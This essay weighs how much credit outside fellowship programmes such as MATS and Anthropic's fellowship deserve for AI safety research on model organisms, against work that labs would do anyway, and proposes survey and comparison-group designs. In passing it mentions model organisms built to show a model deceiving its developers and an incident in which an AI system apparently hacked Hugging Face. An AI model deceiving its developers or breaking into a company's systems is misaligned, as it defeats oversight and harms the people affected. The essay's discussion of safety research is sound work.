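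Parfit thought that people whose individual contributions are zero can still bear responsibility. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot would have killed, neither shot makes a difference, but they have clearly killed the victim together. Parfit therefore adds that an act can be right or wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together help or harm people. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have changed the outcome by all acting differently. This works for a lab and a fellow who could each have done the whole project, because they produced the 10 together. Parfit concedes that he must add something further for cases where five people stand on a platform that needs only four, because then no single smallest group exists. A paper with one more co-author than it needed would raise the same problem.

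The two approaches suit different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice should complete it, since she now has a choice between adding 15 and adding 10. She is the only party still deciding, and with one party the Shapley value equals the counterfactual contribution. A fellow with an offer from a programme whose budget is already fixed is in a similar position. Labs and philanthropic funders are in a different position because they set new budgets every year and can each react to what the other paid for last time. They would do best to talk to each other. If they can't, using shares that add up to the total at least prevents both from claiming the same gain.

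The Shapley value still depends on labels, because one has to decide who counts as a party before dividing the credit. Sempere shows this with a made-up example in which a charity sends out vaccination reminders that are useful only because the Indian government already provides the vaccines. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten separate bodies that are all essential.

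The same thing happens with the invented paper. If the lab's mentor and its computing budget count as separate parties, and neither is any use without the other, the fellow's value falls from 4.5 to 4 and the lab's two parts get 6 between them. If the fellow counts as part of the lab, the lab gets all 10. We therefore have to settle whether Anthropic's fellows are outsiders before we can divide the credit this way.

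An exact calculation would also require a lot of guesswork. For AuditBench's eleven authors, someone would have to estimate what each of 2,047 possible groups of them would have produced, and nobody knows this for any group that never worked on its own. An evaluator could simplify the problem by treating the lab, the fellows and the other authors as three parties, but would again have to choose how to group them.

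### Work that companies would do anyway

Outside work can also displace a lab's own work. Sempere (2019) gives an example from charity, in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets. Britain's aid department would otherwise have spent $500,000 on the same nets, and now spends it on something half as useful. The total benefit is worth $1.25 million, but the foundation's counterfactual contribution is only $750,000, because $500,000 worth of nets would have existed without it. Similarly, if a philanthropist pays a fellow whom a lab would otherwise have paid, the philanthropist's counterfactual contribution depends on what the lab does with the money it saves.

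*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay from 2026, applies this reasoning to AI companies in general. A company has commercial reasons to invest in safety, because safer models protect its brand and make lawsuits and new regulation less likely. In the essay's simplified model, the company spends money on safety until another dollar would earn just as much if spent on making the models more capable. If outsiders do some of the commercially useful safety work, the company no longer needs to do it. For example, if the company would have done ten such projects and outsiders do three of them, the company does the other seven. The total is still ten, so the outsiders' work has roughly zero impact.

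The essay applies the same reasoning to people who do such work inside a company and to anyone who funds it. Its author adds that the company will probably use most of the money it saves to race to build more capable models. Published work could save money for every company that uses it. The author considers this downside minor, though, because the companies' safety budgets are small.

A second mechanism could cancel out even work that no company would have done. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risks, which leads to more safety work. That work prevents further failures, and people then relax. The author compares this process to a thermostat and thinks a recent incident, in which an AI system hacked the company Hugging Face, has sharply increased awareness of the risks and companies' commercial interest in safety. On this view, an outside team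 that prevents small, visible failures may also prevent the stronger response those failures would have caused.

The essay allows for quite large exceptions. Its model applies much less to research that could help prevent a catastrophe but does little for a company's business. The author's examples are ambitious approaches to alignment that may become useful only later, and methods for checking that countries are keeping to an AI treaty. People who care about catastrophic risk may also do a commercially useful job better than people who only want a good score on a safety measure. Some companies may also fund some safety work out of conviction. The author doesn't think funders have wasted much money by overlooking the argument so far, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do relevant work.

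Model organisms could fall on either side of this line. One that shows officials how a model might deceive its developers works a little like an artificial warning sign, because people can learn from it before anyone gets hurt. That was partly the purpose of the founding post by Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic, and the essay's author also thinks demonstrating problems helps raise awareness. But a set of organisms that helps a company improve its own detection tools is closer to what the company might have paid for anyway. AuditBench could serve both purposes.

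#### What the argument leaves out

The essay advises funders to be wary of work that "could maybe also come out of an AI lab in a couple months". Having such work sooner still has some value. If a collection of model organisms will be out of date in two years whoever makes it, releasing it now instead of three months from now gives researchers 24 months of use instead of 21. That adds an eighth of the collection's total value, so the work would have to be cheap or urgent to justify funding. Three months could be worth far more if a company were about to release a model that the collection could help test.

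Open release is a better reason to doubt that outside work merely replaces the lab's. A company with a commercial reason to run an experiment may have no reason to publish it. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper can help competitors or reveal something to foreign governments, and that staff may not want to write one. If outsiders release a model organism that a lab would have built and kept to itself, the lab may gain very little, but everyone else gets a model to study. The Northeastern team could re-test the food-loving models only because their makers had released them. A company also can't provide an independent check of its own results.

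Outside work can also make the company's own work more worthwhile, rather than replacing it as it does in the model. Delaney and colleagues expected this with AI control, the study of how to use an AI model safely even if it is misaligned. They thought companies would be more likely to adopt it if outsiders showed it was promising. Similarly, OpenAI searched for the "toxic persona" after outsiders had found the effect. This is consistent with the essay's own model, because a discovery that raises the return on the next dollar of safety research gives the company a reason to spend more. If three outside projects led a company to do eleven of its own instead of ten, the total would rise from ten to fourteen.

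These replies are much more convincing for some projects than for others. A routine test that several labs need and would publish soon is probably a poor use of a donor's money, while a new discovery or a public collection of models is much harder to dismiss. The essay's objection applies most strongly when a charity pays the fellow but lab staff chose the question, as often happens in MATS's Anthropic stream. Even then, we would need to know whether the company wanted the result for its business or one of its researchers was simply curious. A lab's safety researchers may well pitch projects to fellows because they can't get the staff time to do them.

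### Testing the argument on a forecast from 2024

If companies have little reason to build model organisms, outsiders who build them are mostly doing work the companies would not have done. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues considered whether companies have reason to build them, and found three kinds of weak or negative incentives.

The first was reputation. Customers and journalists pay more attention to visible measures such as content filters, and news that a company had deliberately built a deceptive model might alarm people who didn't know why. The second was regulation and legal liability. Convincing evidence of deception could encourage governments to write new rules, and a company that had shown how its products might be unsafe could find it harder to fight a negligence claim. The third was usefulness. Model organisms are simpler than the most advanced models, so companies learn little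 from them about how to make a better product.

Delaney and colleagues therefore predicted that model organisms would remain unattractive to AI companies over the next few years. They suggested that progress might be slow without money or effort from governments, charities or universities. They made an exception for Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the approach and might continue it despite the usual incentives. If the forecast was right, outsiders who work on model organisms have little reason to worry about the essay's argument, because the companies would have done very little of this work anyway.

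Since then, papers with lab mentors have become common, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all supply mentors to MATS. This doesn't straightforwardly refute the forecast, because much of the activity, including AuditBench, comes from Anthropic, the company that the forecast set apart.

The forecast was also about incentives, and Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the companies' values out of their analysis. A lab mentor's involvement in a paper shows that somebody at the company found the question interesting and that the company didn't prevent the work, but not that the company expected to benefit. A company of Anthropic's size can easily afford to fund a fellow for a researcher's favourite project without a commercial reason.

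The papers don't confirm the forecast either. Delaney and colleagues expected slow progress only if nobody outside the companies provided money or effort. Where MATS pays the fellows, somebody outside did provide money, so the growth in those papers fits the forecast. But the growth could equally have happened because the companies had become keen on model organisms and were glad to let a charity pay. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the companies would have done without the fellows, which is what the forecast was supposed to help estimate.

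The 2024 study's counting rule makes the test even harder, because Anthropic could seem to be doing far more research on model organisms, or hardly any more, depending on where its mentors' fellows published. The study found one paper on model organisms among 80, so even a large increase in the number of these papers would mean little without a new total for all the companies' safety research.

Evidence from the other two companies is more useful because the exception doesn't cover them, and it counts somewhat against the forecast. OpenAI's own staff made models misbehave to find the toxic persona, and Google DeepMind's mentors have proposed at least two projects to build model organisms. Still, OpenAI was investigating a fault that its customers could cause by training GPT-4o on their own data, so it had a much more direct commercial reason for the work than a company would have for building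 most model organisms. And the Google DeepMind proposals were on a list for fellows, which may show only that nobody on the permanent staff had time for the projects.

The companies' incentives may also have changed. If the Hugging Face incident made this kind of research commercially attractive, as the essay's argument suggests, the forecast failed only from that point on. Outsiders who began papers before the incident may have replaced almost no work that the companies would have done, while a similar project that starts today could largely duplicate a company's plans.

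A fairer test would track the share of safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind that goes to model organisms, counting only work that permanent staff, rather than fellows, do on the company's own budget. If that share stayed at around one paper in eighty, the forecast would look sound. If it rose well above that, the companies would seem to have found their own reasons to do this work, although outside discoveries that drew them in could explain part of the rise. The count would miss unpublished work, and a company worried about its reputation or lawsuits would have good reason to keep this kind of work private.

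## Surveys, career records and comparison groups

Fellowship programmes tend to measure their success by where their fellows end up working, because careers are mostly public and a company's private research plans are hard to see from outside. Career records show that many fellows become lab staff, but not whether they would have done so without the fellowship.

### Where fellows go next

Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. In an earlier posting, for cohorts starting in July 2026, it reported that over 40% had received a full-time offer. Both figures can be true, since some fellows may have turned down their offers.

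Nobody can calculate an acceptance rate from these figures, though, because both are minimums and they probably cover different cohorts. Recent fellows may also have accepted an offer but not yet started work. Someone who finished a PhD and joined a year later presumably counts as having joined, even if Anthropic made no offer when the fellowship ended.

Anthropic tells applicants that good candidates would be interested in a full-time role there, so the four-month fellowship is partly a way to recruit. That is a reason to see fellows as closer to the lab than most outside collaborators are. It also makes the 35% hard to interpret, because Anthropic might have hired some of these people without the fellowship.

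When it advertised its ninth programme, MATS reported that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research. More than 200 alumni worked at employers that included both labs (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and outside groups (UK AISI, Redwood and METR), so the total doesn't show how many joined a lab.

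In its next call, for summer 2026, MATS repeated both percentages but no longer limited them to people who graduated before 2025. It also gave a total of 446 fellows, slightly fewer than the "450+" in the previous call. MATS presumably changed whom it counts, so small differences between such figures may not mean much.

According to MATS's biographies, several of the eleven mentors in its Anthropic stream came from outside groups or rival labs. Fabien Roger used to work at Redwood Research, and Kyle Fish co-founded Eleos AI Research. Nicholas Carlini came from Google DeepMind and Stephen McAleer from OpenAI.

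Sara Price is a MATS alumna who is now one of the stream's mentors and one of the Anthropic employees on AuditBench's author list. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Ryan Kidd of MATS gives her as an example of someone Anthropic might not have hired without the programme. If Kidd is right, an outside programme contributed indirectly to AuditBench's Anthropic authorship.

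#### How a move changes the look of old papers

When a researcher changes jobs, readers may credit their earlier papers to the new employer. Roger's papers from Redwood are outside work, but a reader who finds them on the publication list of an "Anthropic researcher" could easily take them for Anthropic's.

If a researcher writes six papers at a nonprofit and four more after joining a lab, sorting the papers by the author's current employer counts all ten as the lab's. When more people move into labs than out of them, this method overstates the labs' share, and the error grows every year as more old papers are reclassified as lab work. Fellows' papers are especially likely to be misclassified, since more than a third of Anthropic's past fellows now work there.

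The opposite mistake affects papers that people write after they move. One former fellow told MATS of plans to pause a PhD and join Evan Hubinger's model organisms team at Anthropic. Any paper from that job would probably list only Anthropic as the affiliation, even if the fellow would not have got the job without MATS. It would be correct to count the paper as the lab's work, but an estimate of MATS's impact based only on papers that list MATS would miss it.

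### Asking people what they would have done

The simplest way to learn what would have happened without a fellowship is to ask the people involved. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid-2024, and 72 of them (46%) responded.

Of those who answered, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. According to 78%, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure presumably covers only people with a publication, because 78% of all 72 respondents would be 56 people, and only about 49 had published. MATS brought publication forward by more than six months according to 10%, and by one to six months according to 14%.

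The 78% is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost any piece of research would "possibly" not have happened if its author had spent the summer differently, and MATS combined "possibly" with "probably", so a reader can't tell how many people chose each. A fellow who had spent the summer differently might also have written something else just as good. Many of the publications were forum posts, which take far less work than training and testing a model organism.

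The 72 replies were a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni. About 85 of them didn't answer, and their answers could change the results a lot. Of those who replied, 56 were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. If none of those who didn't answer were doing so, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field are usually less willing to fill in a survey about it.

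MATS planned to fill this gap by looking up where each former fellow worked. Public records largely solve the problem of non-response for careers, but they don't show what people would have done without the fellowship.

#### Answers from before and during the programme

Fellows who have just enjoyed a few months on a funded programme may rate it too generously. MATS partly avoided this bias by asking the 63 fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme, at the start, what they would most likely be doing if MATS didn't exist. About 24% expected to be doing alignment research on their own, and 13% expected to be doing it with a mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something unrelated, and 13% would have taken classes.

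More than a third of these fellows therefore expected to do alignment research anyway, but only eight people expected to have a mentor. This fits the idea that MATS mostly adds supervision. These answers are more informative than the later 78% because the fellows gave them before they had a paper that could make them grateful to MATS. But the answers were still guesses, and people who plan to do independent research don't always manage it.

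An optional survey from the previous summer is much weaker evidence, because only 17 of 60 fellows compared their time at MATS with what they would have done instead. All 17 thought the alternative would have been less useful, and eight of them thought it would have been "much" less useful. One fellow from that summer would have worked with the same mentor remotely without MATS, so the program gave that person a better place to work but not the collaboration.

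MATS asked the winter programme's mentors, about 20 people from labs and elsewhere, a similar question. Of those who answered, 74% said mentoring took time away from the same projects they pursued outside MATS, and 95% said they would have made less progress on their own work if they had taken another fellow.

These answers matter for any estimate of what fellows add. If a lab researcher gives a fellow two hours a week for ten weeks, the fellow's paper takes 20 hours of the researcher's time, and the field loses whatever those hours would have produced. That may be little time for a whole paper, but a very good mentor with five fellows could lose several weeks of research, and author lists would not record the loss.

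#### What alumni credit MATS with

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. An unsigned analysis of the results lists what respondents thought they had gained. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a reference from a mentor (21).

A fellow who learns to run experiments faster can add to the field's research, but a good reference may only help the fellow get a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have got.

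The analysis also breaks down employers by cohort, but these figures can't show how many alumni joined a lab. In the newest cohort, 94% of the 18 respondents supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, so either the two categories overlap almost completely or the answers were coded wrongly. The analysis treats the whole survey as an upper bound on MATS's impact because successful alumni were more likely to respond.

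### Why good alumni figures can mislead

Even complete and honest survey answers would leave selection bias. A programme picks people who were already likely to do well, so their later success may not be due to the programme. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026).

Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them go on to work in AI safety. That same 80% rate could mean the programme added 20 people to the field, if 60 would have done so anyway, or only two, if 78 would have.

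In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, thinks this supports the less flattering reading, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research without help.

That is plausible, but willingness to come unpaid is rather ambiguous evidence. It suggests that the stipend made little difference to these fellows, not that the mentor did. Someone might offer to work for nothing because they had no other way to get a mentor. A donor could conclude that MATS should pay some fellows less without concluding that the field would be fine without MATS.

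Thomas-Walters adds that a fellow who gets a job contributes to the field only if the employer wouldn't have found somebody equally good, which alumni surveys can't test. That condition seems hard for junior researchers to meet at the moment. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, while the field is short of experienced mentors. Employers could easily provide some evidence by recording, when they hire a former fellow, what they would have done without that candidate and who the other finalists were.

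Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, and doesn't claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed away. Among alumni who founded organisations, Marius Hobbhahn believes that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, while Jesse Hoogland thinks that something like the research agenda of Timaeus would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Both are well placed to judge, though neither can know whether someone else would have done similar work.

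### What a comparison group adds

A comparison group is a set of similar people who didn't receive whatever is being evaluated. Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, and found that none had published a comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. Kidd mentioned that Coefficient Giving had done detailed internal studies of MATS, but these are not public.

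Researchers in other sciences have found cleverer ways to compare like with like, and two of their designs suit fellowships fairly well.

#### When a leading scientist dies

Scientists who work with a star usually publish more than those who don't, but stars also choose good collaborators. Comparing the two groups directly would mix the star's influence with the collaborators' own ability. Looking at people who stop working with a star isn't much better, because they may have stopped for a reason that also affects their output.

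Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying 112 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly while still active. They left out another 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. A sudden death ends a collaboration for reasons unrelated to how the surviving collaborator's research is going.

Azoulay and colleagues traced 5,267 collaborators and matched nearly all of them with similar researchers whose own eminent co-author was still alive. The researchers in each pair had similar career ages, histories of collaboration and publication records up to the death. The team then compared how each group's output changed. For example, if affected researchers fell from 5 papers a year to 4.7 while their matches rose from 5 to 5.1, the estimated loss would be 0.4 papers a year, or about 8%.

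The real loss was a lasting 5 to 8% of publications, adjusted for journal quality, and it took three or four years to become clear. Collaborators whose topics were close to the star's lost more, while those whose star had good connections to funding panels did not lose more. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had mainly lost a source of ideas rather than a powerful friend.

The study is only a rough guide to mentorship because it covers established academics, not trainees. About 8% of the collaborators had once trained under the star, and their output seems to have fallen less, though the difference could be due to chance. Fellows who work with a mentor every week might depend on them much more than a professor depends on a co-author from nine years ago.

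A loss to collaborators is also not necessarily a loss to science. *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008) reports that the researchers suggested another circle might slowly expand to replace the one that shrinks after a death. Their study tracks the people around the star, so it can't show how much of the loss others made up.

#### Applicants near a cut-off

Some funding bodies rank applications and award grants down the list until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are often nearly identical, so a difference in what they publish later is probably due to the grant. Economists measure this effect by plotting applicants' later output against their scores and looking for a sudden jump at the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design.

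Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, applied this design to US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fellowships for young researchers. They used every application from 1980 to 2000, successful or not. A fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

Their companion study, *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), used a related statistical method to examine the agency's standard grants for established scientists. A grant worth about $1.7 million also led to only one more publication in five years, an increase of 7%. The percentages imply that, without these awards, the young researchers would have published about five papers and the established ones about fourteen.

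Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect to the competitive market for research funding, in which a good scientist who is turned down for an NIH grant can often find money elsewhere. The grant could still have helped science more than the small effect suggests. If the rejected applicant takes another funder's money, another scientist may go without it, and the comparison doesn't count the papers that scientist would have written.

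*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, a later study of the same type of fellowship, examines the careers of people who applied between 1996 and 2008. Winning a fellowship raised a person's chance of later getting an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. The gain is useful, but far smaller than a reader might guess from a list of successful former fellows.

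These results apply most directly to applicants near the cutoff for the award. An outstanding applicant might have succeeded without the award, or might have used it much better than a marginal applicant. We can't tell which from this design, because no comparable applicants were turned down.

### Near misses in AI safety

Thomas-Walters proposes a similar study for AI safety programmes. Researchers would take old application scores and look up what accepted applicants and those narrowly rejected were doing 18 months later. The main outcome would be full-time work in AI safety, and the secondary outcome would be publications. The study would not require a survey, but programmes would need consent or another legal basis for reusing the applications.

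The researchers would also have to check which papers count as model organisms research and how much each one depended on a lab. Otherwise the study could show that a fellowship creates researchers, but not that it adds to research on model organisms.

In summer 2026, applicants to MATS's main research track got a combined score, and about the top 600 went on to apply to individual mentors. Those just above that cut-off had almost no chance of being chosen, according to the same analysis of admissions data. It is therefore the wrong cut-off to use for a comparison, because most people just above or below it didn't become fellows.

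The mentors' own rankings are more promising. MATS made about 120 offers and had about 63 people on its waiting list. A study could compare the people on the waiting list with the 60 lowest-ranked people who got an offer, ideally within each mentor's group. It should classify everyone by the first decision, even if they later turned down an offer or got in from the waiting list.

Information from the applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, which suggests that small differences between applicants mean little. This is some evidence that the two groups are alike, but it is not conclusive, because mentors may also have used interviews and test projects in their final choice, and those could contain better information than the forms.

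The small numbers are a bigger difficulty. With about 60 people on each side, the margin of error on a difference in employment rates would be roughly plus or minus 18 percentage points. Pooling four similar cohorts would cut that to about nine. If only one fellow in ten works on model organisms, a single cohort would have about six relevant people in each group, and the result would be mostly noise. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from several programmes.

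Someone who works with ML4Good, another training programme, made the more basic objection that a study of the weakest people admitted will miss most of the value if the best three participants produce more than the other twelve put together. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. Both arguments are reasonable, and a near-miss study can't show which is right. It is still well suited to a funder considering paying for ten more places, since those would go to people near the admission cutoff.

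#### When rejected applicants find another mentor

The comparison assumes that rejected applicants don't get what the fellows get, but many will. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers*, about 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants as candidates for a place, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants.

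Anthropic's posting for its own fellowship lists nine of the eleven researchers in MATS's Anthropic stream as possible mentors. An applicant who narrowly missed a MATS place could therefore be working with one of them a few months later through the fellowship.

Statisticians call this contamination, and it can make a mentor's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose 60% of people with a lab mentor publish a paper on model organisms, compared with 20% of similar people without one. The true effect of having a lab mentor is then 40 percentage points. If half of the rejected applicants find a lab mentor elsewhere, their group's rate rises to 40%, halfway between 20% and 60%, and the measured effect falls to 20 points.

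Leaving out the rejected applicants who found another mentor would make the fellows look better than they should, because those applicants are probably the strongest of those rejected. A safer correction keeps everyone and divides the 20-point difference by the difference in the share who had a mentor. All of the fellows had one and half of the rejected applicants did, so the corrected difference is 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 points. This works only if the mentor is the main thing the programme provides and is about as useful to both groups.

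The figure a funder should use depends on whether the other programmes can add places. If they would create an extra place for the rejected applicant, 20 points is a fair estimate of what the MATS place added. If their places are fixed, a rejected applicant who gets in elsewhere displaces someone outside the study, and the effect on the field could be close to 40 points.

Programmes would have to share records to deal with any of these problems. MATS asked returning applicants only whether they had applied before, not when or how far they got. A common identifier, which could be anonymous, would let researchers follow a person from one application to the next across MATS, Anthropic's fellowship and similar programmes.

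### Mentors who leave

Another comparison, modeled on the study of scientists' deaths, could use mentors who change jobs or stop mentoring. Researchers could match their former fellows with similar people whose mentors stayed, then compare how the two groups' output changed.

Job changes are a poor substitute for sudden deaths in this comparison. A mentor usually knows about a move in advance, can still finish a paper by email, and may take a favourite fellow along. A mentor might also leave because the research was going badly. The comparison would be most convincing when a company reorganisation or an illness made a mentor leave at short notice, but there may be only a handful of such cases.

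Moves between labs could help show how much credit belongs to a mentor and how much to the mentor's employer. Carlini, for example, used to work at Google DeepMind and is now at Anthropic. If a mentor's fellows kept producing the same kind of work at the same rate after such a move, the mentor was probably contributing more than the company. If the work changed sharply because the new employer offered better models or more computing, the lab would deserve more of the credit. A single move would be weak evidence, but a few dozen could show a pattern.

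Timing is also a problem. In the life sciences, the effect took several years to appear, but MATS has existed only since the winter of 2021–22, and a model organism can go out of date in much less time than the effect took to appear.

### Projects that nobody took

Comparing accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed out shows what a programme does for people, but a funder may care more about whether a particular paper would have existed without the programme. A log of the projects from Anthropic's pitch session for MATS fellows would help answer that if it recorded each project's date, its author, any inputs available only inside the lab, how many fellows wanted it and what had happened to it about a year later.

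Simply counting how many of the unchosen projects lab staff later did would create a selection problem of its own. Fellows presumably pass over the duller or harder projects, and lab staff may pass over them for the same reasons. If the lab completes only 10% of the leftovers, it might still have completed a larger share of the projects that fellows chose.

Near misses are useful here too. Some projects attract serious interest but get no fellow, perhaps because the one person who wanted the project got another of their top choices. Comparing these with equally popular projects that did get a fellow would be much fairer. The lab would have to supply the log and disclose any unpublished work, since an outsider could otherwise mistake a private result for an abandoned idea.

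### Drawing lots

A lottery would give the clearest answer. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's article suggested that MATS pick fellows at random from its best applicants in a single round. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing their fellows, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months to arrive. Kidd also argued that even slightly worse choices could do significant harm with so little time left before very powerful AI.

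The objection about mentors is strong against a lottery for every place, but much weaker if the lottery only breaks ties. A mentor who can't decide between two people for the last place loses very little by tossing a coin. Some evidence suggests that such ties are common. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The later ratings typically differed from the first by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two people who eventually did best was first rated "below average".

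Programmes could also draw lots for projects, which would upset fewer people. Suppose a lab has 20 pairs of equally popular projects and enough fellows to take on one from each pair. It picks that project at random and leaves its own staff free to work on the other. If fellows turn 18 of their projects into papers, and staff later write up 6 of the remaining 20, about 12 of the 18 papers exist because of the fellows. The estimate would be too high if supervising the fellows had kept staff from other work, and too low if staff had given up other projects to write the 6.
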